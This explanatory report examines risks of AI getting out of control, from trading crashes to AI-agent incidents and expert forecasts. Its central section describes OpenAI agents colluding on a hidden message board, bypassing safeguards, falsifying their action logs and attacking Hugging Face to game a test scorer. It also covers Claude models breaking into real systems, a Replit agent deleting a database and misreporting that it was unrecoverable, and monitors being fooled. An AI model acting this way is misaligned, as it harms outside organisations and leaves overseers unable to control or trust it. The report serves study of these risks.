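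Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing because they checked what the edits were for, while a count of reversals doesn't show whether bots were in conflict or had completed a task. Some bots did conflict, but the Wikipedia study gives little support to Yasseri's larger claim. Researchers could misread the logs of AI agents in the same way, because a checking agent that keeps correcting a writing agent may appear to be fighting it even when both are doing their jobs.

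### What circuit breakers have achieved

After the Flash Crash, regulators and exchanges introduced more circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far. The five-second pause had come just before E-mini prices recovered, but the safeguards for individual shares had worked less well. When the New York Stock Exchange switched Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture to slower trading, their prices kept falling because orders went to other exchanges, where there may have been even fewer buyers. This account comes from CME Group, which had an interest in showing that the trouble lay outside its own market, but the weakness it describes is real, since a pause on one exchange does little good if trading can continue on others.

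The new rules therefore applied to all the major exchanges. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five, according to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. CME later added Velocity Logic, a safeguard that responds to rapid price movements. It also pauses trading in options whose prices depend on the futures, according to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic*.

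These measures did not end flash crashes. American government bonds had a similar event in October 2014, and the British pound had one in October 2016. A 10% limit would also miss most of the sub-second jumps that Golub and colleagues studied, which averaged about 2.5%. Circuit breakers can limit how far prices fall, but they act only after the fall has begun.

Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Funds were hard to value when trading in some of the shares they held had stopped. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a separate rule stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. These pauses gave investors time to think, but prices continued to fall after several of them because investors had good reason to believe that companies were worth less.

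An outage that stopped trading at CME in November 2025 suggests that a long interruption can lead to larger price moves when trading resumes. Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025) compared the first hour of daytime trading in corn futures after the outage with the same hour on the previous ten trading days, and found that prices moved about five times as much as usual. This was only one morning, the day after Thanksgiving, when markets are rarely typical. Still, news and orders build up while a market is closed, so a pause should last only as long as buyers need to return, and five seconds was apparently enough for the E-mini in 2010.

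### Why most of the damage was reversible

Prices recovered after the Flash Crash partly because the companies themselves had not changed, so traders had a strong reason to buy sound companies' shares at a fraction of their earlier price. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes how, after the pause, trading firms began to see the low prices as an opportunity and turned their systems back on. Falling prices therefore encouraged buying that pushed them back up, as long as traders had time to respond. Nothing similar limited the price of the book about flies, because bordeebook's program followed profnath's upwards. The price kept rising until a person stepped in, but it did no harm because nobody had to buy the book for $23 million.

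Good records also helped. Exchanges know who took part in each trade, and they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades from the Flash Crash. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so an editor can restore one with a few clicks. But recovery was incomplete even in markets. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold shares at half price had to accept the loss. Knight had traded with people who had done nothing wrong, and had to bear the losses from its mistake.

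These programs also could not resist correction. The fund company's program could not avoid a trading pause, and profnath's pricing program could not stop its owner from changing the price. Once people noticed the trouble and knew which system to stop, they could stop it. In the worst cases, the problem was the oversight delay, which was 45 minutes at Knight and probably weeks for the book.

These cases may make recovery look easier than it is in general. Trades, prices and edits to a website are entries in a database, and companies could automate them early partly because mistakes in them are fairly easy to correct. A program that opens a valve in a chemical plant or steers a car can make an equally simple mistake, but nobody can undo the explosion or collision that results.

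## Incidents with AI agents, and measurements from the laboratories that build them

AI agents can write to one another, divide up work and search for ways past an obstacle. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, hundreds of agents did all of this without permission and attacked another company. By comparison, a program that sets book prices can't stop its owner from changing the price, and trading programs can't agree on a plan.

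OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of events from May to July. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, set the dates they could cover and had the right to remove confidential details.

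### A week on the message board

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of them, some allotted enough computation to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

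Late on 8 July, an agent that could not find a solution asked for help on an internal system the agents shared. Others replied, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 600 an hour.

The agents bypassed a series of safeguards to reach the internet and then the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. After one of them gained access to private files, the proportion rose to more than 90% within hours. About 700 agents joined in all. They copied some private data and spread to dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

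One of the investigators had expected to find a few separate escapes by agents trying to steal the test's answers. Both the scale of the cooperation and the reason for the attack surprised the investigator.

### Trying to pass a test

The evidence for the agents' apparent motive is the reasoning they wrote out before they acted. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

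Each agent had instructions to use only the assigned flaw. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without using that flaw. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had reached the answer improperly. The group therefore spent most of its effort trying to fool the scorer, and METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

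OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

Even an overseer who knew that the agents were trying to pass a test would have had trouble predicting that they would attack an outside company. The agents could have pursued their goal in many ways, and they chose this one because of a mistaken belief about how to reach it. Trouble of some kind was easier to foresee, since OpenAI could have known which tasks its models never solved and that the agents rarely gave up on them.

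Training seems to have contributed too. OpenAI reviewed a training run that fed into the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages both became more common during the run. It believes the messaging spread from other tasks, in which it had taught models to delegate work to one another. This is another case of training affecting behaviour more widely than the developer intended.

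### What the group could do

On 9 July a new agent with a large remaining budget took over the work of the agent that had started the board. While active, the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments between agents. METR's investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it.

Some of the group's experiments would have been impossible for an agent on its own. A failed attempt to fool the scorer could ruin an agent's chance of finishing its task. On the board, agents with little budget left volunteered to take such risks, sometimes after heavy pressure from others, and shared what they learned. Several of these volunteers crashed or ended their own runs early. The group also built altered versions of many impossible tasks so that an agent could solve them in the intended way, but METR never saw the group get the test to accept an altered version.

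The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed, the agent had disguised commands. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and gave little thought to people, but human investigators read the same records. All the falsifications METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones.

The agents often coordinated poorly, duplicating work and ignoring requests to pause. During the week METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. METR is unsure how much of the collaboration helped and how much was a distraction.

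Peer pressure also weakened restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack would harm real infrastructure, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. That looks like the herding in the Music Lab experiments, although these agents also had a common aim and were nearly all copies of one model. They could even understand cryptic messages with almost no context, which METR thinks may be because they were so alike. A thousand varied agents might have found it harder to cooperate, and more of them might have objected.

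### How it ended and how late anyone noticed

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

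By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks, where they gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

The oversight delay was therefore eight days, counted from the breach of Hugging Face, in an attack that had drawn in most of the agents on the board within hours. Counted from the first unauthorised message, which an agent left during training on 12 May, the delay was 68 days. In late May, one team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests.

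The restart amounted to an accidental repeat of an experiment. Within about a day agents had set up a new board, and some hours later another agent, unaware of the first, set up the one that became popular. The cooperation therefore did not depend on one unusual agent and was likely to happen again under those conditions.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough on 11 July if someone had been available to respond and had believed the alert.

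OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the research model, so the incident falls short of the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. It would probably count as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, since nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion. But for more than a week, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, so nobody there was directing them.

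### AI agents as investigators

At one message a minute, a person would have needed 29 working weeks to read the whole board. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, which used about $400,000 worth of computing.

METR describes these agents as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and frequently failed to highlight the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described an agent's plainly deceptive use of stolen access without making clear that it was deceptive.

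The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. This investigation of a real incident therefore had the problem of an overseer sharing a model with the systems it watches. METR did not catch the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It still thinks the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The main events are well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face kept their own records of them. Finer estimates, such as how many messages concerned each topic, are less reliable.

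### Other incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

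The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

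Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models were doing what the test asked based on false information. That is a fair account of most of what happened, but a weak defense of Opus 4.7's behavior, since it continued after working out the truth. Anthropic also warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) mentions a similar case at Meta in August.

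The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in late July in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off filters against misuse. One agent invented false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

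Agents have also done damage in ordinary use. In the incident that Stix and colleagues mention, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin in July 2025. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

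### Agents inside AI companies

In February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess how far such behaviour might go. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission (*Progress Report*, 2026). The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

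The events of July fit this assessment quite well. Agents pursued their own project for over a week while nobody was looking for it, and OpenAI stopped them once it looked. METR had also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned in private, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. The best models still have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which gives overseers an advantage as long as that remains true and they read the reasoning.

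METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly an example of the first behaviour, though some agents had begun to gather access and information because these might help the group later.

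### How often it happens

An incident proves that something is possible, but judging how likely it is also requires knowing how many times agents did similar work and nothing went wrong. The number of known incidents could rise because agents behave worse, because people use them more, or because somebody starts checking. In METR's list, 21 of the 24 cases from public sources came from Anthropic's own reports on its models, which probably reflects who publishes such cases more than whose models are worst.

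Two of the reviews from July 2026 do supply a denominator.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all models | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, and most of that difference must come from what they tested and counted. AISI gave every agent internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. Anthropic included every run in which a model might have got online, but counted only actual break-ins. OpenAI's results also depended on the test setup. When it retested its models on ExploitGym with the software and instructions that normally surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise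 infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

Neither rate should therefore be applied to office assistants. But even a rate of one in 23,501 would produce about 43 break-ins in a million runs.

These rates also count each run as a separate event, although in the worst incident the runs influenced each other. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 4% of them. That figure is a misleading estimate of each agent's chance of misbehaving, because most of the 1,200 joined after finding what the others had built. With 100 agents there might have been no board, and with 300,000 there might have been a much larger one. Forecasting its size would require knowing how readily each new agent joins and how this changes as the group grows, which none of the reviews measured.

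### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

None of these agents was trying to design its successor. The attack on Hugging Face slowed AI development, because OpenAI paused some training afterwards and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The evidence on self-improvement comes from figures the laboratories publish about their own work.

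Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post on the pace of AI development that month, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

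Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026).

These findings can all be true, because the share of work that AI does does not measure acceleration. If Claude writes nine lines of code for every line a person writes, its share is 90%. That share is the same whether engineers write half as much code as before and spend the time saved on better ideas, or write as much as before while Claude adds minor tools that nobody would otherwise have made.

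Even when AI takes over work completely, the time saved may be smaller than that work's share of the total. If the 26% of research that Claude led had previously taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same people could finish everything in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. In practice they would gain less because they have to supervise Claude, unless the work it took over had been holding up everything else.

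Success rates on single tasks are also hard to interpret. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours to do, or 45 minutes to hand over to an agent and check, and the researcher does the task anyway if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, delegating takes just over three hours on average, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. At 46%, it takes about 2 hours 20 minutes, a saving of roughly a fifth. An agent with an independent 46% chance of success on each task would complete a project of five such tasks without human help only 2% of the time. But that is 32 times as often as at 23%, so a modest-looking rise in the success rate could come shortly before a large change in how much agents can do alone.

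Google DeepMind's finding is more relevant to acceleration because it concerns results. The company tracks its models' abilities with an internal index, which had been rising at a steady rate. AI may still have contributed to that rise, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI's help. This could partly explain why the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The situation may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the October report did.

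To find out whether AI development is speeding itself up, a laboratory would have to measure how much sooner a new model arrives because of the previous one, after allowing for extra chips and staff. It would have to repeat this over several generations, because whether the process runs away depends on whether those gains grow or shrink. The published shares and success rates make such a feedback loop more plausible than it was a year ago, but they don't measure how much each model speeds up the next.

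## What experts and forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Nobody can directly measure the chance of losing control of AI, so people often ask experts to estimate it. Their estimates cover almost the whole possible range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers one much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Bengio and colleagues also found that experts' views on loss of control vary greatly. According to Veiga, they describe the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

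### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts collected predictions from 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed AI studies, as Gizmodo reported. These respondents were about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted.

Some respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. Even so, the answers look more like rough impressions than calculations.

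The wording of the question affected the dates even more. Survey respondents' combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

The low response rate adds to the uncertainty. Half of those who answered the question about control put the risk at 10% or more. Among all the researchers contacted, that share would be 7.5% if nobody who ignored the survey agreed with them and 92.5% if everybody did, though neither extreme is plausible.

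Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Critics of the movement say speculation about the future distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. This concern may be a good reason to study other things, but it doesn't show that the survey's estimates are too high.

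A later survey by University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers, mostly by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation.

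Karanam fairly concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios, but this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks a flood of misinformation is almost certain could easily name misinformation rather than extinction. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show how researchers reacted to it.

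### What the warnings of autumn 2026 mean

Several prominent people made more specific predictions in the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He gave one estimate in a lecture in Toronto, described in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), and another while speaking as a private citizen in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure after a colleague resigned over safety, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). Veiga reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared their expectations in *AI researchers debate what we should do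 next* (Patel, 2026).

| Who | What might happen | When | On what condition | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | None; developers may or may not slow down | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Safeguards are inadequate | Over 10% |
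| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents becomes able to take over the internet | In six months to a year | Companies don't spend more time on safeguards | "Might" |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | None | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | None | Over 50% |

Only Hubinger's figure is a probability that everyone dies. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would still call it a takeover if nobody did. Amodei's warning is about what agents might become able to do, and they might not do it. Erdil and Kokotajlo estimated how capable AI will be, and a very capable machine could still be docile,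 as Good hoped.

The estimates also cover different periods. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 50% risk over three years is about 21% a year. But neither Hubinger nor Christiano expects the risk to be spread evenly. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low. Christiano said that much of the risk lies later in the three years.

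The conditions a forecast assumes may matter most. Suppose the chance of a takeover within three years is 50% if development continues at full speed and 10% if governments slow it down, and there is an even chance that they will. The overall chance is then 30%. One person could truthfully give any of these three numbers, depending on the conditions assumed, and a newspaper could mistakenly report them as a disagreement.

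Christiano also worries that slowing down may not work. He argued in the interview that the laboratories' security is too weak to stop thieves, so if one laboratory paused for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He therefore wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

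Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a "significantly more than" 10% chance of takeover if they take no precautions that would slow them. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these forecasts imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to a takeover within the year. Applying 30% to Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion would give a 6% chance of takeover before 2029. Erdil did not make this calculation and may be much more optimistic about control, but it shows that someone who expects slower progress than Christiano does can still have reason to worry about the next few years.

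Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about whether AI can improve itself quickly without more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence that such improvement could continue for long is weak, and expects full automation of work around 2040. They disagree about how long r in the growth equation for self-improvement stays above 1 when the supply of chips is fixed.

None of these probabilities comes from counting past cases. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, recently put the chance of doom at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". "Doom" also has no agreed meaning. Some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

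Experts' guesses still deserve some weight. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. A warning from an expert whose long-held view has shifted with the evidence is more informative than another from someone who has always expected disaster. But the mathematical results are evidence only of ability, and Christiano's forecast also depends on what goals the systems will have and whether people can stop them.

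### A review of the risk from existing models

Companies have begun to publish detailed arguments about how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could conceal. The report judged that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was "very unlikely", but that if a model did have it, catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely" to be prevented.

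METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

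The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the process.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

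These conclusions don't contradict Christiano, who was talking about models developers might build over the next year. METR's reasoning gives his concern some support. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model needs a new safety argument. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the corresponding risk from the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible", and that rating was soon out of date too. Anthropic lists, as a limitation of its 2026 report, the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

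### Where the two sides part

Optimists and pessimists might disagree because they have different values or because they expect different things to happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which by using language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They identified 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the premises behind each. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, a total of 9,182 pairs.

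In 82% of the pairs of arguments about existential risk, the two conclusions were incompatible. This was true of only 37% of pairs about AI and jobs and 26% about AI and human relationships, so people who seem to disagree on those subjects often hold compatible views. The two sides on existential risk mostly agreed about present facts and values, but differed in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.

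LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects new technology to bring countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more, because there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

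Each argument depends on a doubtful assumption. LeCun's assistants would have to recognise attacks that other models miss, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Yampolskiy's standard is stricter than necessary if people can catch most bugs before they do permanent damage.

The study's sample is limited because podcast guests don't represent all experts, and the 9,182 pairs come from far fewer people, some of whom made several arguments. The language models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of all the speakers' conclusions, though two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Still, Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project reached a similar diagnosis by having opposing experts work together for months. Those experts hardly changed their minds, which suggests that clarifying a disagreement is easier than resolving it.

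### How good the forecasts have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about the speed of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most people, but still expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models scored 94% by September.

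Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about timing. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. If we stretched Amodei's warning in the same way, agents might become able to take over the internet in six months to three years. That would still be soon, but any extra time would make a great difference to people trying to build safeguards.

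Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and others published a scenario in 2025 called *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. A forecast between the usual ones and *AI 2027* would have done well.

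These results deserve some caution. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo were partly grading their own forecasts. Many of the predictions also depended on the general pace of AI, so most of them failed together when AI advanced faster than expected. Hundreds of such failures are closer to one surprise than to hundreds of independent ones, and progress over the next 18 months could instead be slower than expected.

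The forecasting record is most useful for judging arguments that rely on slow progress. Anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought capable AI was decades away should now be less confident. The record doesn't test the argument that people will be able to correct failures, because neither revenue nor mathematics scores measure that ability. Kokotajlo could be roughly right about the speed of AI research and still be wrong about whether people will lose control.

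Forecasts of catastrophe are also very hard to check. Suppose that one forecaster gives a takeover a 10% chance in the coming year, another gives it 0.1%, and you trust them equally. If the year passes without a takeover, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to only 53%, because the first had also given that outcome a 90% chance, compared with the second's 99.9%. Even if the first had said 50% over three years and the second 1%, after three years without a takeover you should still give the first about a one-in-three chance of being right.

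If governments slow AI development after a forecast that assumed full speed, the forecast goes untested, and its warning may be part of the reason they slowed it. Forecasters could learn more from predictions about frequent events, such as in how many of 100,000 runs an agent will exceed its permissions, or how many days a company will take to notice. These predictions would test beliefs about control as well as speed, though accurate ones would not prove that anyone can predict a takeover.

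## How the claim differs from the killer robots of film

More people have seen an AI takeover in a film than have read a forecast of one. In these films, the machines usually turn against their makers on purpose. The claim that AI becomes harder to predict as it gets faster, larger and more connected doesn't depend on machines rebelling or being robots. People who judge the claim by the films may fear the wrong things or dismiss the subject as fantasy.

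### Four stories about machines out of control

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory mass-produces artificial workers out of living tissue. The workers come to hate their masters and kill almost everyone, then find that they have lost the secret of making more robots. One of the company's managers insists that the number of robots it made depended on demand, not on the management.

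In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. It later sends a robot disguised as a man back in time to murder the mother of the survivors' future leader.

In *Runaway*, another film from 1984, written and directed by Michael Crichton, robots do housework and tend crops. They sometimes malfunction, but they don't revolt. A police squad tracks down the faulty ones, called runaways, and switches them off. The worst killings happen because a criminal has fitted robots with chips that make them attack people. This is the least famous of the four stories, but its mixture of ordinary faults and human misuse is the closest to what AI systems have done so far.

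### Film and claim compared

| | Typical killer-robot film | The claim about runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Hatred, or fear of being switched off | None needed; a fault or a mistaken goal is enough |
| Body | Humanlike robots | Mostly software on ordinary computers |
| Number | One mastermind, perhaps with an army | Anything from one system to thousands, often built on the same few models |
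| Pace | A sudden awakening, then a long war | From under a second to several years |
| Visibility | Obvious to everyone | Often hidden in logs that nobody is reading |
| People's part | Victims and heroes | They build, connect and instruct the systems, and may fail to watch them |
| Reversal | Heroes destroy the central machine | Usually possible, but sometimes late, costly or incomplete |

A film needs a villain the audience can see and a fight that somebody might win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned of a "good story bias", which leads people to overrate scenarios that would make a good plot. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent a week trying to fool an automatic examiner, a scenario with little dramatic appeal.

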